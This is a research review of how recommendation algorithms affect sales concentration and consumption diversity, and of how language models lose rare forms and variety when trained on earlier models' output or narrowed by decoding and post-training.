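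The researchers computed Gini coefficients over subcategories of products, such as film genres, within each of the retailer's 16 departments. With purchase-based recommendations, the coefficient rose in 15 departments, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. In toys it rose from 0.71 to 0.81, and in home and pets from 0.68 to 0.80. In clothing it did not change. View-based recommendations had a weaker effect. The coefficient rose in 12 departments, significantly in four, and did not fall significantly in any. When the researchers repeated the analysis for individual products, concentration rose significantly in every department with both types of recommendation.

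Group size could have distorted these comparisons. Only about 2,000 people in each recommendation group bought anything, compared with 12,851 in the control group. Fewer purchases leave more products with no sales, which raises the Gini coefficient. Lee and Hosanagar repeated the analysis with groups of equal size and got similar results.

The researchers found no consistent effect on the variety that individuals bought. Most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so there was little variety to measure. The researchers learned more by linking two subcategories whenever the same customer had bought from both. In the group with purchase-based recommendations, the top subcategory had links to 61 others and 5.6% of all sales, compared with 43 links and 2.2% of sales in the control group. Customers were combining more kinds of products, but the recommendations were leading many of them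 to the same ones.

Less popular subcategories sold more with recommendations than without them. Their share of sales fell only because popular subcategories gained even more. A Gini coefficient depends only on shares, so it cannot distinguish this from a market in which niche products lose customers.

### Music and podcasts on Spotify

Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020), however, found in Spotify listening records that people listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when an algorithm did. Those whose listening became more diverse over time had shifted away from algorithmic recommendations. The study was not an experiment, so the pattern might partly reflect who relies on recommendations and when.

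Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) summarise that study in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* and report a randomised experiment of their own. It ran for two weeks in 2019 with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try". The control group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network chose using each person's music history and demographic data.

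To measure individual diversity, the researchers used the 13 categories into which Spotify sorted podcasts and computed the Shannon entropy of each person's listening,

H = −Σ s꜀ ln s꜀

where s꜀ is the share of the person's streams in category c. The entropy is 0 if all streams are in one category and about 0.69 if they are evenly divided between two. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the treatment group.

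Personalisation also increased the number of people who streamed any podcast by 36%, which complicates this comparison because the extra listeners might simply have had narrower interests than the rest. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either set of suggestions, and found that their entropy fell by 0.070. The estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and those who listened only because of personalisation. If people who streamed nothing are counted as having an entropy of 0, personalisation raises average entropy by 21%, because more people listened.

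Aggregate diversity increased. The researchers measured how much each listener's mix of categories differed from the average mix, and this measure rose by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The rise mainly shows that listeners became less like one another. But listening also became less concentrated, with the Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts falling from 0.692 to 0.642. The group consumed more variety even though individuals consumed less, which is the reverse of the diversity paradox.

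### Why the experiments disagree

| | Retail experiment | Podcast experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the control group saw | No recommendations | Popular podcasts |
| Basis of the tested recommendations | Views or purchases on the site | Music history and demographic data |
| Updates during the experiment | Every three days | None |
| Individual diversity | No consistent change | Fell |
| Concentration | Rose | Fell |

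Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. Differences in measures cannot explain all of the conflict, because the Gini coefficient fell in their experiment and rose in the retail one.

The control groups better explain the difference in concentration. Spotify's control group saw what amounted to a bestseller list for their demographic group. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, sales with either collaborative filter were less concentrated than with a bestseller list but more concentrated than with no recommendations. Both experimental results fit that pattern.

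The control group may also help explain why individual diversity fell. The ten most popular podcasts among, say, German men in their late twenties probably cover several categories, whereas ten podcasts chosen to match one person's taste are more likely to resemble one another. Neither experiment compared personalised recommendations with both a popularity list and no list, so these explanations remain untested.

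Neither experiment provides much evidence about feedback either. Spotify computed its suggestions from data collected before the experiment and never updated them, so no loop could form. The retailer updated its recommender, but only for two weeks. Listening in Spotify's treatment group moved back towards the control group's soon after the experiment, although Spotify changed how prominently it displayed podcasts in the same period.

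### Two simulated years

For longer periods, the evidence comes from simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues started with real histories from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, then simulated two more years of choices. The number of items each person chose on a given day matched the real data, but the simulation determined which items.

For each choice, a simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, which plays the same role as r in the urn model. A user who followed it picked from a list of 20 suggestions, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. Otherwise the user chose from a separate set, of which 40% were generally popular items, 40% were the user's own past favourites and 20% were random items new to the user. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices so far. They tested eight algorithms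 at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

At the end of the two years, individual diversity often looked higher where users had followed the recommender more. The effect was strong for Last.fm and slight for Amazon. But during each simulation, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate and with every algorithm. Comparing only the final values hides this decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average individual Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.40 with a low adoption rate and from 0.20 to 0.30 with a high one. The high-adoption users end with more diverse consumption than the low-adoption users, but less diverse consumption than they started with.

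This changed the researchers' earlier interpretation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), which used only Amazon data, had reported that the loop made individual purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand. The newer paper attributes this apparent paradox largely to comparing different adoption rates at a single point in time.

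Individual diversity declined even at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody followed the recommender, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. The rule for independent choices repeatedly offers users their past favourites, which could narrow consumption on its own. The measure may also contribute, because when someone has bought several things once each, any repeat purchase raises the coefficient.

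Effects on total demand depended on the algorithm and the market. On Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient generally rose with the adoption rate. With the SpectralCF algorithm, it rose from 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 to 0.95 at a rate of 1. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. On Last.fm, the adoption rate made much less difference. The most popular artists attracted almost no new listeners and gained plays mainly because existing listeners returned to them more often. In both markets, concentration increased more slowly as the simulation went on and seemed to approach a limit.

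### Which algorithms make users more alike

Barlacchi and colleagues also measured how much users' histories overlapped. On Amazon, three algorithms (SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2) more than doubled the average overlap as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1. On Last.fm, no algorithm raised it by more than about 15%. ItemKNN, a simple method that suggests items often found in the same histories as a user's past choices, lowered it slightly.

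Accuracy tests run before the simulations suggest a reason. In the Amazon test, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the items across all users, DCN-V2 4.1% and BPR 7.5%, while each of the other five algorithms recommended at least 39%. So the three algorithms that later made users most alike were already recommending only a small part of the catalogue before any feedback occurred. Accuracy did not require such a narrow range, since SGL, the most accurate algorithm on the Amazon data, also recommended the most items, at 71%.

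Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared conventional recommenders with newer, generative ones. A conventional recommender gives each product a single identifier and scores the products against one another. A generative recommender gives each product a short sequence of codes. The first code identifies a broad group, and later codes make finer distinctions. The recommender generates these codes in order to recommend a product, but it still selects from existing products.

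The researchers used an LLM to play about 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys and games, each with a profile based on a real customer's history. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated buyer saw five products and chose one, and then the researchers retrained the recommender. They tracked how similar the lists shown to different buyers became, using the same overlap measure as Barlacchi and colleagues.

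| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

For office products, the two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, produced lists that overlapped less between buyers than the conventional recommenders' lists did. For toys and games, TIGER's lists overlapped the least and OneRec's the most. OneRec's overlap rose from about 0.048 to a peak of 0.103 in the fourth round, then fell to slightly above its starting point.

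Codes based on patterns of past choices narrowed recommendations more than codes based on product meaning, possibly because past choices already reflect popularity. Larger generative models kept more of the codes in use. But every simulated buyer had to choose one of the five products on display, which is equivalent to an adoption rate of 1. Real shoppers can search for something else or buy nothing, so these results probably overstate how quickly a recommender narrows what people see.

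### How firm the prediction is

This research supports one fairly firm prediction, that sales will probably become more concentrated if a shop starts recommending products based on past sales to customers who previously had no such guidance. The urn model explains why, and the retail experiment found the effect across many kinds of product. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the changes in that experiment ranged from almost nothing in clothing to 0.15 on the Gini scale in outdoor products. If personalised recommendations replace a popularity chart, concentration will more likely fall than rise, though this prediction rests on one field experiment and one set of simulations. It is uncertain whether recommendations make what each individual consumes more or less varied.

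The research does not predict that concentration will grow until one product has the whole market. In the urn model, if the white product loses, it still keeps a share of p(1 − r), which comes from customers who ignore the recommendation and prefer white anyway. That share is about 14% when p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, and zero when r = 1. How much the loop concentrates the market therefore depends heavily on how many choices people still make independently of it.

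All these predictions concern how people divide their choices among existing products. The podcast experiment measured which categories people listened to, but no podcaster made a different programme in response. A real market can gain new products while its recommender is running. Fleder and Hosanagar suggested that a growing catalogue might spread sales out more than recommenders concentrate them, but left that question to later research.

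## What happens when models learn from earlier models' text

Models write part of the web text that later models learn from, so the catalogue changes while the feedback loop runs. Drift and selection both affect which words, phrases and ideas survive. Drift is the random loss of rare forms when a finite sample is copied repeatedly. Selection is any filter that gives some texts a better chance than others of reaching the web, readers or a training corpus.

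### Losing rare forms by chance

By the formula given earlier, the chance that a one-in-a-million word is missing falls from 37% in a batch of a million words to about 0.005% in a batch of ten million. The risk depends on how many times the word is expected to occur in the batch. A single round of copying can easily lose a word expected to occur once, but it almost never loses one expected to occur ten times.

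Drift therefore continues in larger batches, but it affects rarer things. In a batch of a trillion words, a one-in-a-million word should occur a million times and is safe. Anything that occurs only once or twice can vanish, such as the only description of a village custom or a turn of phrase that one writer uses. At web scale, drift threatens particular facts and phrasings much more than vocabulary, so a count of rare words in a training corpus could miss the loss.

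Riis ran the loop on public-domain books by Arthur Conan Doyle (about 4 million words), Jane Austen (601,000) and Charles Darwin (356,000), using a trigram model, which predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous two in the current text. In each of 12 rounds, the model's output replaced some or all of the text. The table gives the share of the original words and three-word sequences that remained at the end.

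| | Words, all text replaced | Sequences, all text replaced | Words, a quarter replaced | Sequences, a quarter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 47.3% | 21.1% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| Austen | 44.9% | 16.9% | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| Darwin | 40.8% | 16.5% | 82.5% | 65.6% |

Three-word sequences disappear faster because a sequence can recur only if all three words survive and the model produces them in that order. When the model reaches a pair of words that no longer occurs in its text, it chooses the next word using only the single preceding word, and its prose becomes more generic. Some losses are welcome. When Riis added spelling variants to the Austen text, the loop reduced their number, though it also removed correctly spelled rare words.

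In Riis's model, a form that fills k of the M places in the text eventually dies out with probability 1 − k/M, and otherwise takes over the whole text. Replacing less of the text in each round delays this outcome without changing the odds. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) simulated loops in simple statistical models. The number of rounds before a model got stuck on one outcome grew in proportion to the size of the sample. At that rate, a common form in a trillion-word corpus would last roughly a trillion rounds. Within a few model generations, drift can remove only forms that occur a handful of times.

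### Publishing what is typical or what is good

Selection can work much faster, and its effect depends on what the filter favours. Riis calls a collection of texts shallow if a short window of preceding words gives all the available information about the next word, and deep if text further back also helps predict it, as when the last line of a proof depends on a definition on the first page.

Suppose writers that see only a short window of text learn from a shared record and publish into it, perhaps after thinking several words ahead. Riis proved that if they publish whatever is typical of the existing record, the record can settle only into a shallow state, in which thinking ahead no longer helps. If they publish only what meets a standard of quality, correctness or novelty, the record can keep structure that extends beyond their window. For example, a proof checker can accept a valid proof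 that is much longer than the window of the program that wrote it.

This more hopeful result depends on the strong assumption that the standard requires structure no short-window model could produce. Software tests and proof checkers plausibly require it, but an editor who likes smooth, familiar prose may not. Riis notes that selection in open-ended prose may reinforce what people already favour. The proof also covers only gradual preferences, since a hard cut-off can make the published text change abruptly.

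A filter can preserve depth without preserving variety. In the runs on Doyle's fiction, Riis tried a filter that favoured words from which the model could continue for several steps without falling back on a shorter window. This preserved longer patterns but made the text more repetitive. Filters that let through only finished work also remove the failed attempts, which a later model might need to learn how to debug or search for a proof.

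All these proofs concern n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it. In the unsmoothed version that Riis analysed, a word that vanishes from the text can never return. An LLM gives every token some probability and can assemble a word it has never seen from smaller pieces, so it may revive a form missing from its latest training text. It may also fail to learn a rare form that is present. Riis does not claim that LLMs obey the n-gram equations, but the theorem described earlier connects LLMs to these proofs. Under that theorem, a sufficiently flexible model reproduces the next-token probabilities of its training text, including any changes caused by drift and selection. The drift theorem also leaves out new human writing, which can bring a lost form back at any time.

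### Loops that follow taste

Suppose a model gives half its stories happy endings and half sad ones. People publish one of every two stories and always choose a happy ending over a sad one. A sad story is then published only when both candidates are sad, so the share of sad stories falls from 50% to 25%. If each new model learns from the stories published in the previous round, the share then falls to 6% and then to 0.4%. Three rounds of this selection nearly eliminate sad stories, which drift alone would leave in place almost indefinitely. But if half of each new collection comes from human writers who still write as many sad endings as happy ones, the share of sad stories settles at about 29%.

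In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues analysed curated loops, in which people pick a model's outputs according to a fixed preference and the next model learns from the picks. They proved that the models come to satisfy that preference as fully as possible. A steady supply of real data keeps the loop stable. Whether such a loop makes texts more alike depends on how widely people share the preference.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared ways of filtering model-written training text, using two LLMs with about seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten rounds, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that another LLM scored highest. The scores reflected whether a passage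 was consistent, kept its meaning when summarised, and contained recoverable answers to questions.

Without the quality filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "it was Anna who called" disappeared early. The models also began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung", and irregular verb forms declined by 42.7%, compared with 15.3% when the filter was used.

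The researchers also scored how systematically the form of a sentence matched its meaning. Without filtering, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three rounds, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It ended at 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Discarding 30% of the text at random made almost no difference, so the quality filter's higher score came from its choice of which 30% to discard.

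These losses came from sharpening as well as drift. Sharpening is a model's tendency to produce common forms more often than they occur in the text it learned from. The researchers introduced a form of it by sampling with settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones at every step. The experiment was also harsher than the web because no new human text entered the loop after the start. But each fresh copy kept what the original model had learned from human text before the experiment, which probably slowed the decline.

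### Replacing old text or adding to it

The best-known experiment on such loops appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) concluded that training indiscriminately on model output causes "irreversible defects" and makes the tails of the original data disappear. They reported these effects in LLMs and in two simpler kinds of model.

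*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the language experiment. Researchers further trained OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text that its predecessor had generated. They measured each model's perplexity on real text, which indicates how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some sequences that it would never have produced.

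In this chain, each model learned only from its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the result changes if researchers keep the old data and add to it. A simple example shows why. Suppose a statistician estimates a population's average height from n measurements with variance σ². A computer then generates n artificial heights with the same variance around the estimate, and the statistician makes a new estimate from those alone. Every round adds an independent error with variance σ²/n, so after t estimates the total is

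t × σ²/n

and it grows without limit. Now suppose the statistician keeps all the earlier heights. At the t-th estimate, the newest batch is only one part in t of the data, which divides its error by t and the variance of that error by t². The total is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²/n

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times σ²/n. After ten estimates, the variance is ten times its initial value if the statistician replaces the data each time, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression.

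Keeping the old data doesn't always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that for any sample size n, there is a family of models in which the first model, fitted to n real samples, is accurate, but the second, fitted to those samples plus n generated ones, can collapse. The probability of collapse does not shrink as n grows. They constructed these families to show what is possible, so LLMs may well behave better. But a proof that LLMs are safe from collapse would have to use some property of LLMs beyond the fact that developers keep the old data.

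According to a summary in *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, so the share would have to approach zero to prevent it. In the height example, if 1% of every dataset comes from a faulty generator whose heights average 10 cm too high, the estimate will be 0.1 cm too high however many heights the statistician collects, because more data reduces only random error. In a loop, however, the generator also changes, and a better model may contribute smaller errors to the next dataset.

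Judging by what they publish, developers seem to add to their old training data rather than replace it. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed the documentation of three model families (Llama, GPT and Phi) and found that developers reused earlier sources while adding new web text, although recent documents give few details. Because computing power is limited, Vu and colleagues think it is most realistic to assume that developers keep all their data but train on a sample of fixed size. If the stored text doubles and humans wrote none of the new text, the share of human-written text in that sample halves.

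### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which they sorted into three families.

| What changes | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; growth without limit |
| Shape of the output | Variety shrinks to nothing; distinct groups vanish or blur together; rare data disappear; output appears that has no counterpart in the real data |
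| Benefit of more data | Error no longer falls with dataset size in the usual way |

Many of the apparent contradictions come from these definitions. Perplexity in the OPT-125M experiment rose and then levelled off, so the models collapsed if any rise in error counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then also levelled off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues have used strict definitions, including any rise in error and a change in how much additional data helps. Their warning about small shares of synthetic data is compatible with a bounded error.

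The set-ups also differ in ways that better wording would not remove. They vary in whether the chain of models keeps human text or discards all of it, and in whether a faulty generator stays fixed or improves.

The forecast about uniformity concerns only part of the table, mainly shrinking variety and the disappearance of rare data. Average error measures both poorly. Suppose rare forms account for one token in a thousand, and the probability a model assigns to each of them falls to a hundredth of its former value. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by less than half a per cent, even though the model has almost stopped producing those forms.

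Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic scenarios are avoidable, because developers keep their data from one generation to the next and are improving its quality, but they regard the threat to the tail as real. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so they aren't neutral judges of the dispute. Their distinction between average performance and the tail does not depend on which side is right about catastrophe.

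### Several models learning from one another

On the web, a model's training text may come from many models. Vu and colleagues tested the effect of this with two copies of a small LLM. They trained one on science questions, the other on school mathematics problems, and both on the same collection of books. In each of 15 rounds, the models generated text for a shared pool. The researchers then trained both models on a mixture of the models' original human data and the pool.

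The table shows results for two Llama models with one billion parameters each. Loss is the prediction error, so lower is better. Similarity is measured between the embeddings of the two models' outputs.

| | Start | After 15 rounds, human data only | Half from the pool | All from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
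| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on mathematics | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When half their data came from the pool, each model improved at the other's speciality and lost almost no skill at its own. Each model's text carried information the other had never received directly. The models also became more alike, whereas they had grown apart on both specialities when each learned only from its own human data. Aggregate diversity can therefore fall while each model becomes more versatile, much as in the diversity paradox.

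For books, however, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without any model-written text, because both models kept training on the same books. Sharing a human corpus can also make models converge, so finding that two models have grown more alike is not enough to show a feedback loop. The experiment also used small models and added no new human writing after the start.

Models can converge without retraining. Wang, Pang and colleagues put 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies into a shared database and asked three chat models, from American, Chinese and French companies, for one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. In each round, each model read a random half of the database before answering, and one of its answers was then added. After 60 rounds, 180 of the 200 posts were AI text. The combined distance between the models' average answers had fallen by about three quarters, and all three predicted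 continued mainstream adoption alongside volatility and security concerns.

This setup is closer to the Music Lab worlds, where people also saw a record of earlier choices, than to training. The models' parameters never changed, so a fresh database would presumably have restored the differences. The result is relevant to chatbots that search the web before they answer, but it is weak evidence of what a later model would learn from the same posts.

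### How much human text is enough

The amount of real data needed depends on whether the loss comes from drift or from sharpening. Drift can occur even in a model that only estimates how often a coin lands heads. The model generates a large number of tosses, the next model learns from them, and the process repeats. Without outside data, the estimate eventually reaches 0% or 100% and stays there. Jangjoo and colleagues showed that in simple models of this kind, one real observation per round can prevent this, no matter how many generated ones are used with it.

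Avoiding that fate is a low standard, though. For a fair coin, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that with one real toss per round, the estimated chance of heads varies across the whole range and is as likely to be near 5% as near 50%. With 50 real tosses per round, it is within five percentage points of 50% about two thirds of the time. The formula depends on the number of real tosses, not their share of the sample. Even a small share of human text on the web amounts to billions of words, which ought to protect all but the rarest forms from drift. However, Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the models they analysed.

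Against sharpening, the share does matter. Suppose a rare form makes up a fraction h of human text, and every model produces it at only 80% of the rate in its training corpus. If human writing makes up a fraction λ of each new corpus, the form's share changes from μ in one round to

λh + (1 − λ) × 0.8μ

in the next, and eventually settles at λh / (0.2 + 0.8λ). With no human text, it falls to 11% of its original level in ten rounds and continues towards zero. With 10% human text, it settles at 36% of its original level, and with 50% at 83%. As in the urn model of recommendations, independent human input (new writing or choices not shaped by the loop's earlier output) sets a floor.

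Keeping old text helps here as well. If each round adds a batch of model text as large as the original human corpus and nobody deletes anything, the form still has 66% of its original share after ten rounds, but that share keeps falling slowly because no new human text arrives.

The constant 80% is a simplification, because models can penalise a form more heavily the rarer it becomes. This happens when their "temperature" is lowered, a common way to make output more predictable by boosting likely tokens. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that repeated sampling of this kind can make a single output dominate the dataset, even when each round includes a limited amount of outside data. How far a loop homogenises text therefore depends heavily on how much its models boost likely tokens, which researchers can measure before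 any retraining.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) tested different shares of human text on a GPT model with 125 million parameters. In each of 50 rounds, the model trained on about a million tokens. Some came from Wikipedia articles not yet used in the experiment, and the rest came from the previous model's output. With no new human text, the variety of words and short sequences in the output fell almost to zero. With 10% human text, variety stayed close to that of a model trained only on human text, and predictions of unseen articles kept improving.

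This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested no share between 0% and 10%, and counting different short sequences would not reveal the loss of rare facts. The human text was also clean, new in every round and correctly labelled, which nobody can ensure for text from the web.

The same researchers proved that if real data keep arriving and all the data accumulate, the model converges on the distribution the real data come from. Let α be the share of real data in each round's additions, and let p stand for how quickly the model would learn from real data alone, so that its error after t rounds would shrink like t⁻ᵖ. Apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α, the theorem guarantees that the error in the loop shrinks at least as fast as

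t^(−min(p, α))

A loop can satisfy this guarantee and still improve very slowly. If p = 0.5 and half the additions are real, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error bound, apart from that factor. If only a tenth are real, halving the bound requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand. The theorem also assumes that models sample faithfully from what they have learned, with no sharpening. Wang, Niu and Li acknowledge that cross-entropy, the usual error measure in LLM training, does not directly meet their conditions.

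*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a different way, by proving that training stays within a stable region when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. No single threshold can suit every purpose, because the rarest forms need the most protection. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the probability that a rare category will fail within a given number of rounds. In its setup, each new model trains on fixed amounts of fresh real data and its predecessor's output.

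Fresh human text can restore only the variety it contains. Wang, Niu and Li proved that if the incoming real data have a constant bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. They also note that much online writing is now produced jointly by people and AI systems, so it is neither purely human nor purely AI-generated. If people who read and edit AI text begin to write more like it, adding human text will bring models closer to how people write now, rather than how they wrote before.

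## Whether AI text is narrower before any loop begins

Researchers measure how much variety a model removes by comparing its output with human writing or with the output of an earlier version of the model.

A language model that matched its training corpus exactly would produce text as varied as the corpus. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the metaphors for time in the corpus compare it to a river, 30% to a thief and 10% to a glacier. In answer to 100 requests, the model would write about 60 river metaphors, 30 thief metaphors and 10 glacier metaphors. The output becomes narrower only if the model chooses the river more than 60% of the time. Sharpening of this kind moves text towards the most common form rather than blending the forms, so the common description of LLM output as an average of the web is wrong if taken literally.

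### From 60/30/10 to 80/18/2

Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, is one source of sharpening. The temperature setting T replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so 60, 30 and 10 become 3,600, 900 and 100, or 78%, 20% and 2% of the total. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely options. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps the most likely options until they add up to at least 90%. The river and the thief reach that total, so the glacier is discarded. Real programs apply these settings to each token rather than to whole metaphors, and the effects accumulate over an answer.

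The other source is post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot. In one common method, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the LLM to write answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If p(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

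q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose people prefer the river to the thief 69% of the time and to the glacier 87% of the time. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, with β = 1, the thief gets 0.45 times the river's weight and the glacier gets 0.15 times. Applying these weights to the 60, 30 and 10 gives 60, 13.5 and 1.5, or 80%, 18% and 2% of the total.

| Illustrative shares | River | Thief | Glacier |
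|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Preference training, β = 1 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Preference training, β = 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.3% |

Nearly a third of these people preferred the thief to the river, yet the thief lost 40% of its share, and with a weaker penalty it would lose 70%. The effective number of options, e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy, falls from 2.45 in the training text to 1.76 in the fourth row. It would be 3 if the three options were equally common.

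The example assumes that people prefer the typical answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested a related point by having 25 people rate each of 750 chatbot answers. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating among answers that people rated about equally good. Such a model may score two equally good answers differently, and training would then favour one of them for no good reason. But some of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to be weaker when ratings hardly vary. The researchers also did not check whether the favoured answers were more typical.

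### Before and after post-training

Comparing models before and after post-training gives more direct evidence that it narrows output. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight open families for a one-sentence solution to the climate crisis. They worded the request 64 ways, such as asking for the "most promising" approach, and collected 50 answers to each wording from every model. They extracted the key terms from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics.

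The key terms varied less after post-training, and even less in larger post-trained models. Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy more often, and nuclear energy, socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. In the large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those in the base models. The paper describes this as 45 times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of a base model's answers mentioned renewable energy, an odds ratio of 45 would raise that to 95%.

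The same pattern appeared in answers to questions about poverty and homelessness, where the average embedding distance between key terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The answers mentioned universal basic income more often and landlord reform less often. Some of this narrowing may reflect better instruction-following, since a request for the best solution in one sentence invites a single answer. Which ideas disappear also depends on the developer. Newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the older post-trained models.

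Qiu and colleagues compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after successive stages of post-training. The average embedding distance between the models' answers was 0.252 after training on example answers, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Preference training therefore made the models' answers more alike in meaning, although some differences in formatting grew.

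Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that post-training causes AI text's recognisable style. Mahapatra compared how often 24 stylistic features appeared in 13 models' output and in samples of human text. On average, the models used "delve into" about 37 times as often and numbered lists about 19 times as often, but semicolons only 3% as often. Base models' output showed similar patterns, and none of four base models differed significantly from its post-trained version. But four pairs are too few to settle the question, and even a thirteenfold rise in average overuse in one pair was not statistically significant. The human samples also covered many genres, while the models mostly wrote explanations, which tend to contain more lists. Still, if models use a phrase 37 times as often as people do, their text is not an average of human writing.

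### Fifty answers to one request

Jiang and colleagues also produced the best-known measurements of uniformity. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. The average embedding similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a social media page about success.

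Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline than the original study's. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a decoding method meant to increase variety. So a real effect remains after allowing for the shared subject and task, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

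Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers among models' metaphors for time, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an LLM label 2,150 answers from the original study and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% contained a river. These results undermine the description of two groups, but they still show one idea dominating the answers.

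Even so, nobody knows whether the models use the river metaphor more than people do, because it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time and neither study has human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

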